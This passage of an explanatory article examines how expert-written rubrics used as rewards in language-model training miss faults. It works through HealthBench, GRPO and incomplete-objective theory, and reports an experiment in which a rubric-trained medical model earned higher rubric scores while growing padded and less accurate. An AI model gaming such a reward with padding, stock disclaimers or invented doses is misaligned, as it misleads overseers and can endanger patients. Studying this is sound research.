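# When Expert-Written Rubrics Miss a Failure: Unlisted Errors and Padding in Rubric-Based Training of Language Models

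## How an expert's checklist becomes a training reward, and what falls outside it

Language models first learn to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then train them further to answer questions usefully. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm makes answers like the better-graded ones more likely. Grading is simple in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final number with the known solution or run the code against tests. Answers to questions about a headache, a contract or a research plan can't be checked this way, because many different answers are acceptable, and an accurate answer may be incomplete, while a complete one may still contain a dangerous sentence.

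Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses a checklist in place of the missing check. For each question, an expert (or, more cheaply, another language model) lists statements that should be true of a good answer and weights each one. A second model decides which statements hold for the answer, and the weighted result becomes the grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement. It defines a rubric for language models as a set of criteria that are explicit, organized, separable into independent units, and checkable in a way that other evaluators can reproduce.

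An expert writing a rubric can list only the merits and faults they think of. If no statement in the rubric mentions fabricated claims, harmful asides or padding, the model loses no reward for producing them, and training can make them more common. A small invented example shows how.

### One question, two answers

A woman in late pregnancy asks which painkillers she can take for her back. A physician writes a *per-item rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for this one prompt:

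- The response advises against ibuprofen and similar drugs at this stage (weight 5).
- The response names paracetamol as the usual alternative (weight 3).
- The response explains which symptoms should send her to a doctor (weight 2).

Response A is short and accurate. It covers ibuprofen and paracetamol but leaves out the warning symptoms. Response B covers all three points but includes a made-up maximum daily dose of paracetamol that is three times the safe limit.

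The *judge*, the model that applies the rubric, now returns a yes or a no for each criterion. In the experiments of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge receives the prompt, the response and the whole rubric in one call, writes a short explanation for every verdict, and has instructions to answer no if any part of a many-part criterion fails. They combine the verdicts into a reward as follows:

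$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Weights are positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. A response therefore earns points for each desired property it has and each undesirable property it lacks, and dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler version that divides the weighted sum of met criteria by the sum of all weights. They note that this division makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weighting.

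The painkiller rubric has no negative weights, so both formulas give the same result. The judge's verdicts are all correct, and they give Response A a score of (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 and Response B a score of 10/10 = 1.0.

The reward then has to change the *policy*, the usual name for the model in training. Both research teams use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that comes from 2024 work on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (16 in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues), the judge scores all of them, and GRPO gives each response an *advantage*, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

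$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how far each update can go. If A and B make up the whole group, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1. B scores 0.1 above the mean and A scores 0.1 below it, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore makes B, the answer with the threefold overdose, more probable and A, the accurate answer, less probable.

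GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response. It raises the probability of every word in B, so it reinforces the sentence with the invented dose as much as the sentence about warning symptoms that earned the extra points. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the score gap. If the physician had given the warning symptoms a weight of 0.2, B would still receive +1 and A −1. Larger groups weaken this effect, but a minor criterion can still decide which of two otherwise equal answers the policy learns from.

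Suppose the group also contains a response C that meets all three criteria and gives no false dose. C scores 1.0, as B does, so the two receive the same positive advantage. Whether false doses become more common then depends on how often they appear in the same answers as the content that earns points.

### HealthBench, a rubric collection written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions, is a large set of expert-written rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 unique criteria from 262 physicians, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points, according to Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians contributed over 11 months. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026)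 report in *ClinConsensus*, and language models generated most of the conversations. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to grade responses against the criteria.

HealthBench handles negative points differently from the training formula above. A "yes" on a negative criterion means that the bad behavior is present, and its points come off the total:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The denominator counts only positive points, so a score can't exceed 1 but can fall below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, an evaluation of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a hemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure despite treatment. A response earns 10 points for an instruction to call for help in its first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific dosing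 of factor replacement. It loses 10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no specific dose and never told the clinician to call anyone. On those four criteria, it scored (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12. In the protocol that Shi and colleagues describe, such a score stays negative, and only the average over all conversations is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

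The choice between the two formulas makes little difference to training. Let $P$ be the sum of a rubric's positive points and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of its negative points. Then $R = (P s + N)/(P + N)$. The hemophilia response has $P = 25$, $N = 10$ and $s = -0.12$, so $R = 0.2$. For any one prompt, $R$ is $s$ rescaled and shifted, so both formulas rank a group of responses in the same order, and their advantages are identical once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Neither formula accounts for a fault that no criterion covers.

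Negative points also protect only against the faults they name. The 10-point penalty in the hemophilia case is for an omission. Leaving out one sentence lowers the score by 20 points, 10 unearned and 10 subtracted, while adding a harmful sentence would not lower it under those four criteria. Other HealthBench penalties do target false statements. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) draws on a ten-criterion rubric for an emergency physician's question, where one criterion penalizes the false claim that vasopressin should replace epinephrine but would miss a different false statement about epinephrine.

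It therefore helps to sort criteria by what the judge has to look for, whether their weight is positive or negative. A *presence-based criterion* depends on whether the response contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and an *absence-based criterion* depends on whether it is free of something, such as errors or forbidden content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort HealthBench's criteria this way and found that 76.1% of the weight was on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones.

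HealthBench criteria also differ in how widely they apply. Most belong to a single conversation, like the one on factor-replacement dosing. A small set of "consensus" criteria recurs across many conversations and covers general conduct, such as whether a referral to emergency care comes early and clearly. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 34 of them, with 30 distinct wordings. A few are broad enough to cover faults that nobody predicted. For example, in a case about writing up a clinic visit, Ravichandran and colleagues list one that rewards a factually correct, safe and complete response. But only 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have a consensus criterion with positive points. In the other 1,329, catching an unforeseen error depends almost entirely on the criteria physicians wrote for that conversation.

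### Three ways for score and quality to part

The false paracetamol dose earned full marks because the rubric had no line about doses. Even with such a line added, the same overdose could go unpenalized for other reasons.

Suppose the physician had added "states the correct maximum daily dose of paracetamol", and the judge had ticked it on seeing a number next to "maximum". The rubric would then be sound and the judge at fault. Judge error is common enough to matter, and on HealthBench it can be measured against 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against them (a measure that weighs "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and equals 1 for a perfect match), and it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed among themselves. So some apparent judge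 errors are borderline cases on which experts also disagree. But all of these verdicts concern the 34 consensus criteria, so they are weak evidence about how well the judge handles tens of thousands of narrower criteria on drugs, doses and test results.

Suppose the added line had read "states a maximum daily dose of paracetamol", with no requirement that the figure be right. A judge that ticked it for Response B would be following the instructions, but the criterion would be rewarding the wrong thing. A criterion can also contradict good practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, estimates how often this happens in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. Of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria, 150 concerned non-medical matters such as formatting. The analysis found that the relevant guideline supported 881 of the remaining 985 and contradicted 28, or just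 under 3%. The guideline did not address another 67, but these may still be right, since physicians can learn things from practice that no guideline covers. A language model classified the criteria, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3% after manual checks, so some of the 28 may be misclassified.

Weights can also be wrong, and they are harder to audit. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating rubrics automatically from guidelines, objects that HealthBench's weights were set by hand, with no stated rationale or formal link to the ranking of medical evidence. *GAPS* competes with HealthBench, but it is right that nobody can derive from a published source why one line is worth 7 points and the next 8.

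The original painkiller rubric has neither problem. Its three criteria are medically reasonable, and the judge applied them correctly. The overdose scored full marks because of a *rubric omission*, which means that no criterion checks for an important fault in the response. The term refers to something missing from the rubric, not from the response. What follows is mainly about rubric omissions.

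Omissions are also the hardest of these failures to find. Someone can check a suspect verdict with a better judge or a suspect criterion against a guideline, but an omission leaves neither to check. Gunjal and colleagues print a machine-written rubric that might look thorough despite a large gap. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric gives five points for the correct formula and five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents. It gives fewer points for the worked calculation, the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, the interpretation of the base deficit and the use of the patient's data, and it deducts one point for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. A response could satisfy all of these criteria, also recommend a dangerous dose of potassium, and keep its full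 score.

Finding an omission requires judging the response without the rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues build their study on that idea. To isolate judge error, they have a *reference panel* of three stronger judge models, none of them used in training, apply the same rubrics to the same responses. To isolate faults in the rubrics, they compare the panel's rubric-based preferences with *rubric-free judgments*, which are ratings of overall quality from judges that never see the rubric. These can disagree because a criterion is bad or because one is missing, and the study groups both under "rubric-design limitations". The researchers found such disagreement with machine-written medical rubrics, and the same pattern on HealthBench.

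### Why trainers use rubrics anyway

A rubric score is fixed and, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) puts it, "only a *proxy* for quality". Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises such a score while moving away from the quality it stands for. The alternatives are proxies too. One is a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give each response a single number. Such models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, and they need large volumes of comparisons. Another is to ask a judge model for an overall mark from 1 to 10. Both methods combine accuracy, completeness, safety and style into one number, which doesn't show why a response did well.

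Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give interpretability and control as two of the main reasons for using rubrics. A hospital, for example, can give emergency advice more weight than tone. Rubrics also extend a method that already works for problems with known answers. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a mathematics problem of this kind is a rubric with one criterion, "the answer matches", at weight 1. Applying the same training loop to medical advice therefore requires only a longer list of criteria and a judge in place of the answer key. In their experiments, policies trained on rubrics did better on HealthBench than policies trained on a judge's overall mark.

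A physician who reads the three painkiller criteria can notice that none of them mentions doses and add one that does, whereas a mark of 8 out of 10 has no criteria to amend. But a judge that rates the whole answer could mark it down for a false dose that no one had thought of in advance.

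## Why optimizing a partial list can lower what the list leaves out

Response B lost no points for the false paracetamol dose, but training does not necessarily make an unpenalized error more common. If rubric training changed only what the criteria mention, the policy would invent about as many doses after training as before. Training lowers an unlisted quality only if something connects it to the listed ones, usually competition for a limited resource. Economists worked out the consequences of this competition for employees in 1991, and AI researchers later proved general results for automated systems. Research on how teachers grade essays adds a reason why an expert's list is partial.

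### One budget, two kinds of effort

Let the quality of a response depend on two efforts. Coverage effort, $c$, goes into including the facts and advice that a good answer needs. Checking effort, $k$, goes into making sure they are true. Both have diminishing returns, and together they use up a budget of 1:

$$Q = \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{k}, \qquad c + k = 1$$

An even split gives the highest quality, $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$. If a rubric rewards only coverage, the reward is $\sqrt{c}$, which peaks when all the effort goes into coverage. Quality is then 1.0.

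| Coverage effort | Checking effort | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A policy that starts in the top row improves by both measures until it reaches the even split. After that, the reward keeps rising while quality falls, and a trainer who watches only the reward can't tell when quality began to fall. Quality falls most at the end of the run, where moving the last 0.05 of effort from checking to coverage raises the reward by 0.03 and lowers quality by 0.20. Chen and colleagues describe a related weakness in real rubrics, whose scores become less informative near the top of the scale, where ranking errors do the most harm.

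A language model doesn't get tired, so "effort" has to mean some other limited resource. It could be the length limit on a response, the amount of reasoning the policy writes before answering, or the reader's attention, which padding uses up. Even if nothing is limited, covering more can make an error more likely, since each fact added to satisfy a criterion could be wrong. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with twenty has a 46% chance.

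### What the theorems about incomplete objectives prove

The example has two qualities and one formula, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove results for any number of qualities and a wide class of formulas in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and would like more of each. A machine acts for this person, but its objective, the *proxy*, includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. All the attributes draw on a common allowance, so once it runs out, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The only assumption about the machine's algorithm is that it eventually maximizes the proxy.

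By Theorem 1, if a machine's changes settle to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed allowance to raise a listed one. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. This is why checking effort falls to zero in the example, even though the rubric doesn't penalize checking.

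Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this result isn't surprising and that the final state may not be bad. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it must be bad. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. The second is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of utility, some floor is low enough to guarantee that optimizing the proxy ends at or below that level.

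Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. Optimizing a proxy made of only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and, if no value can go below zero, leaves the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1. During this optimization, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose.

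How much a missing attribute matters therefore depends on how far it can fall. In the two-effort example, checking stops at zero and quality can't go below 1.0. Leaving false doses out of a medical rubric is more dangerous than leaving out courtesy, because a false dose can kill the patient, while rudeness only makes the patient less comfortable. The theorems describe where optimization ends up, but a real training run stops after a limited number of updates. They show the direction in which optimization pushes a missing attribute, but not how far it will have fallen when a particular run ends.

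One of the two remedies the paper analyses is to hold the missing attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Suppose a policy puts 0.2 of effort into coverage and 0.5 into checking, and wastes the rest of its budget. If training can't reduce checking, coverage can rise only to 0.5, which raises quality from 1.15 to 1.41. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, it is difficult to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. GRPO's limit on the size of each update doesn't protect them, because many small updates can add up to a large decline.

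The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either supplies a new proxy or switches the machine off. In the worst case this gains nothing, since the machine might ruin a missing attribute for a negligible gain in a listed one before anyone could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, which means that it lowers a missing attribute only where this helps a listed one. They also define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of the allowance it uses:

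$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$, $U$ is the person's utility and $C$ measures how much of the allowance is in use. According to Theorem 3, small improvements in the proxy also raise utility if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities. With coverage effort at 0.2, more coverage is worth 1.12 per unit of effort and more checking is worth 0.56, so a rubric that rewards only coverage is a good choice at that point. When effort is split evenly, both are worth 0.71, and the trainer should stop or rewrite the rubric. Using both remedies at once, with the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each step, leads to the best feasible state.

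Training systems that revise their criteria as the policy changes resemble this remedy, but the theorem assumes a very well-informed trainer. Its model limits how many attributes the trainer can put into the proxy, but not what the trainer knows. The trainer can rank all $L$ attributes by sensitivity, including the ones left out of the proxy, whereas a physician who has never thought about false doses can't include them in a ranking.

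### Why a weaker reward can produce better work

In a principal-agent problem, one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work that the principal can't fully observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in writing and speaking. The opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better.

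The article's example of a home contractor shows how the opponents can be right. The contractor divides their attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. How burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, and a job done with no attention to the unmeasured part is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality. With a fixed wage, the contractor still does some work, because people in the model don't mind working up to a point. Up to that point, they also don't care how they divide their time, so they follow the homeowner's wishes. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

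When the two tasks compete less completely, some bonus may be worthwhile. For one measurable task and one unmeasurable task, and provided the agent does some of each, the best bonus on the measurable one has the same sign as

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how fast the cost of the unmeasurable task rises with effort on it. The bonus for the measurable task should be smaller when the tasks compete more strongly for effort and when the unmeasurable task is more valuable. The best bonus can even be negative, which means the principal should discourage a useful activity.

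*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems and notes that the structure of their performance metric is unusually transparent. A rubric is an extreme case, since anyone can read which qualities earn points. The comparison between a policy and an employee is less exact. A policy has no salary and no preference for moderate work, but it has habits from earlier training, including some tendency to state true things. These habits correspond to the work that a contractor does on a fixed wage.

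To weaken the incentive, the trainer has to stop training earlier, penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, or mix the rubric score with another reward. Unlike lowering a bonus, halving every rubric score would change nothing, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. In the table above, stopping at the even split would be ideal, but finding that row requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

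### When unlisted qualities hold steady or improve

All of this assumes that the listed and unlisted qualities compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which places both theories in the same principal-agent framework, gives the standard terms. Two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and *complements* if it makes it easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula covers both cases. For complements, $C_{12}$ is negative, so the best bonus is larger than it would be if the measured task were the only one.

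The two-effort example changes in the same way. Suppose that looking up a fact in order to include it also corrects some of the policy's other statements, so that each unit of coverage effort does the work of half a unit of checking as well:

$$Q = \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{k + 0.5c}$$

With a spillover of a half, putting all the effort into coverage gives 1.71, the highest of any split, so leaving checking out of the rubric does no harm. With a spillover of a fifth, the coverage-only rubric gives 1.45, while the best split gives 1.50. The omission does no harm once the spillover is above about 0.38.

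Some unlisted qualities don't compete with the listed ones. There is no obvious reason, for example, why training on a rubric about drug interactions would make a policy's spelling worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by assuming that every attribute uses some of the common allowance. A weak policy may also be so far below what it could achieve that coverage and accuracy both improve for a long time before they conflict.

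Experiments are needed to determine which of these cases applies to a given rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured declines in a medical policy, so this kind of competition is more than a theoretical possibility. It is more plausible for some omissions than for others. Brevity competes directly with any rubric that rewards inclusion, whereas accuracy can rise or fall, depending on whether the policy satisfies criteria by using better information or by making more claims.

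### Criteria that experts notice only in the work

In both theories, the principal knows about the qualities that go unrewarded. The homeowner wants careful work but can't measure it. Rubric authors often don't know which qualities they have left out, a problem the education researcher D. Royce Sadler described in the assessment of student work. *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989) collects more than 50 published criteria for judging writing, from accuracy and coherence to flair, while the usual published lists contain seven to ten.

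No teacher can apply fifty criteria at once. Sadler calls the ones a teacher is consciously using *manifest criteria* and the rest *latent criteria*. A latent criterion stays in the background until a piece of work seriously violates it. For example, a teacher might not think to list legible handwriting until an essay arrives that nobody can read. People seldom remark on what is normal, so the qualities an expert takes for granted are the easiest to leave off a list.

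A physician who mostly reads competent colleagues' advice has little reason to write the criterion "does not invent a maximum dose". The physician would think of it after reading Response B, but writes the rubric before the policy produces that response. Training may also make common a fault that was rare in any sample answers the physician saw.

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, develops this into an argument against relying on fixed lists. He uses *indeterminacy* to mean that a grading scheme can't produce fully valid grades for all works from its own criteria and combination rule, however clearly they are worded. He describes teachers who judge a work mediocre although it does well on every criterion, or brilliant although it doesn't. Sometimes they can name the missing criterion, but they have promised students to use only the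 published ones. Many quietly adjust the scores on individual criteria until the total matches their overall judgment, a correction that a rubric reward lacks.

Sadler proposes a test for whether a set of criteria is sufficient: nobody should be able to find, create or adapt an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or a poor one that does well on all of them. Reinforcement learning with a rubric in effect searches at length for responses that do well on all the criteria, without favoring the good ones among them. A rubric may therefore pass Sadler's test when a teacher tries a few dozen essays, but fail it after a policy has tried many thousands of responses.

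A work can also fail overall without any single serious fault. Sadler's 1989 article makes this point with an argument from the psychologist Amos Tversky. If a work is slightly below expectation on each of ten criteria, an assessor may not notice the shortfalls and may pass it on all ten, even though together they make it unsatisfactory. Padding can work this way, since each extra sentence looks harmless but the whole answer ends up too long.

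The evidence for Sadler's account is mostly qualitative. His six observations about grading come from conversations with academics, and he doesn't report how often each problem occurs. He also accepts that overall grading has well-documented faults: a strong essay lowers the grade of an average one that follows it, assessors become more lenient or severe over time, and knowledge of the student affects the mark. More recent figures are consistent with his account. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a study of legal tasks in which rubric scores recovered the quality ranking of responses with a correlation of only 0.150, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparisons. Missing criteria could explain that gap, but so could bad weights or judge errors.

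### Faults an author could have listed, and faults nobody could foresee

Some criteria are left out for lack of time or space. Sadler calls this the sampling effect, because a list of six to twelve criteria is always a selection from a larger pool. The missing criterion for the invented paracetamol dose is an example, since wrong doses are a familiar danger. More careful authors and longer rubrics can reduce such omissions.

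Other faults depend on what the policy happens to write. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that a rubric's author can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting that should appear, but that listing all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false is much harder. A physician writing a rubric can often foresee a type of fault, such as a false statement, but not the instance, such as a citation of a guideline that doesn't exist or a claim that paracetamol thins the blood. The physician can write a general criterion against false statements, but the judge then has to recognize each one without the physician's help.

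Combinations of qualities are even harder to cover. A confident tone and a speculative diagnosis may each be fine alone, but together they are dangerous. Sadler's discussion of interactions implies that even six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations. A weighted sum of separate verdicts accounts for a combination only if the rubric writer makes it a criterion of its own. Sadler also argues that some qualities may be impossible to put into words, because people learn to recognize them only through experience. A physician might see at a glance that an answer would frighten a patient but be unable to write a criterion that a judge could apply.

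## A medical model that gained on its rubric and lost in overall judgment

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment on whether rubric training damages the qualities a rubric leaves out. They trained a small language model on medical rubrics and had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the *base model*, the same model before rubric training. The three judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric for that question. They usually chose the trained model when they had the rubric and the base model when they didn't.

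### The training run and its rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model that could already answer questions, for five passes over 12,519 medical questions. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the reference panel's majority verdict on 92.1% of criteria. The panel's scores on the same rubrics rose along with the training reward, so judge error can't explain most of the gain. Judge error explains much more of the gain in a parallel run with a weaker judge.

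*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models wrote the rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Several models each draft criteria from the question, a reference answer and some general principles for good rubrics, and another step merges their drafts. A final step compares two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that tell them apart.

In one example, a patient who has had ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it touches the floor. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining the role of circulation and gravity, 8 for describing how blood pools in a lowered foot, 7 for mentioning healing and inflammation, 6 for the effects of the cast, 5 for possible effects on nerves, and 10 for a list of warning signs. These items are all medically reasonable, but covering them makes the answer longer.

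All the weights in these rubrics are positive. Li and colleagues tried adding criteria with negative points but decided against them. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 on HealthBench after training with positive criteria alone and 63.2 with penalties included. They attribute the lower score to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. That may be right, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics that mostly give points for what a response includes, so a higher score doesn't show that the model did equally well on faults that HealthBench rarely checks.

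### The same judges, with and without the rubric

For the main comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The same three models gave both the rubric-based and the rubric-free verdicts, so any difference between the two comes from the models' instructions. For the rubric-free verdicts, each model received the question and both answers, with the answers shown in both orders, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

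In the headline result, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it. The paper's counts give slightly different percentages. They exclude prompts that produced a tie either with or without the rubric, and they are reported for verdicts decided by a majority of two and for unanimous verdicts.

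| | Majority (432 prompts) | Unanimity (255 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model wins with the rubric, base model without | 304 | 195 |
| Trained model wins both times | 69 | 38 |
| Base model wins both times | 51 | 21 |
| Base model wins with the rubric, trained model without | 8 | 1 |
| Share won by the trained model with the rubric | 86.3% | 91.4% |
| Share won by the base model without the rubric | 82.2% | 84.7% |

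Neither column reproduces 85.8% and 78.4%, most likely because of how ties were treated. Under majority voting, the two figures can't both be shares of all 500 prompts, because the 68 prompts with a tie would have to add 93 wins, and each can add at most one. Both figures are possible if each excludes only its own ties. The reversal holds whichever figures are right, because when judging without the rubric, each judge individually also preferred the base model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

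For these pairs, knowing which answer won on the rubric was almost no help in predicting which one the rubric-free judges would prefer overall. Under majority voting, the two verdicts agreed on 27.8% of prompts, close to the roughly 26.6% expected if they were statistically unrelated and had the same overall win rates. The judges chose the base model 82% of the time when the rubric favored the trained model and 86% of the time when it favored the base model.

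### Longer answers, better only on completeness

The rubric-free ratings, averaged over the three judges, show where the trained model lost:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
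| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges' scores rose for completeness and fell for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The size of the changes varied more between judges. Factual correctness fell by 1.11 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and by 0.55 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 350 words to more than 900, so a patient who asks one question has to read about two pages.

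Mahmoud and colleagues trained three other policies in the same way, varying the judge and the subject. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the science questions also came with machine-written rubrics. The base model came out ahead in all four runs, which the paper charts using GPT-5.4 as the only rubric-free judge:

| Subject and training judge | Length, as a multiple of the base model's | Change in overall rating |
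|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 | −0.31 |

Within each subject, answers grew less in length and the overall rating fell less when the judge was stronger. But length doesn't fully explain the decline, because answers grew less in the science run with the weak judge than in the medical run with the strong one, yet the overall rating fell further. The trained model did best in the science run with the strong judge, where it still won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

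### Most of the weight rewards putting things in

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge must check. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with 1.1% in neither group. The table lists the categories, with the two absence-based ones at the bottom.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
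|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Correctness of the content | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoidance of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety disclaimers improved most, by almost 35 percentage points. A sentence telling the reader to consult a doctor fits nearly any medical question, so adding one is an easy way to earn points. The rubric-free safety rating still fell slightly.

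Half the weight goes to criteria that require specific statements, such as the explanation that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. These criteria reward accuracy, but only in the statements they require.

The weights also meant that the policy could lose little by neglecting the absence-based criteria. The share of presence-based weight it earned rose by 14.9 points, from 27.6% to 42.5%. Multiplied by those criteria's share of the total weight (0.902), that adds about 13.4 points to the total score. The base model met 51.6% of the absence-based weight. Losing all of that would have lowered the policy's score by only 4.4 points (0.086 × 51.6), about a third of what it gained from inclusion. It actually lost 2 points of absence-based satisfaction, which lowered the total by less than 0.2 points.

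The boundary between the two groups is debatable. The classifier counted style as presence-based, but one of its examples, a criterion for clear language without jargon, also checks that jargon is absent. Moving the entire style category to the other group would still leave a large presence-based majority, with a split of about 79% to 20%.

The small rise in the correctness category is harder to explain. The trained policy earned slightly more of the category's weighted points than the base model did, and the category includes criteria such as a requirement that an answer contain no medically incorrect statements. Yet the same three judges rated the trained policy's factual correctness lower than the base model's when they worked without the rubric. Perhaps the judges check more carefully when told to count errors, or perhaps many criteria in this category concern one particular fact. Either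 way, the few general accuracy criteria in these rubrics didn't capture the decline.

### False statements multiply because claims do

As in the two-effort example earlier, accuracy could have fallen because the policy checked its statements less or because it made more of them. To find out which happened, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the factual claims, and how many were incorrect, in responses to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different stages of training.

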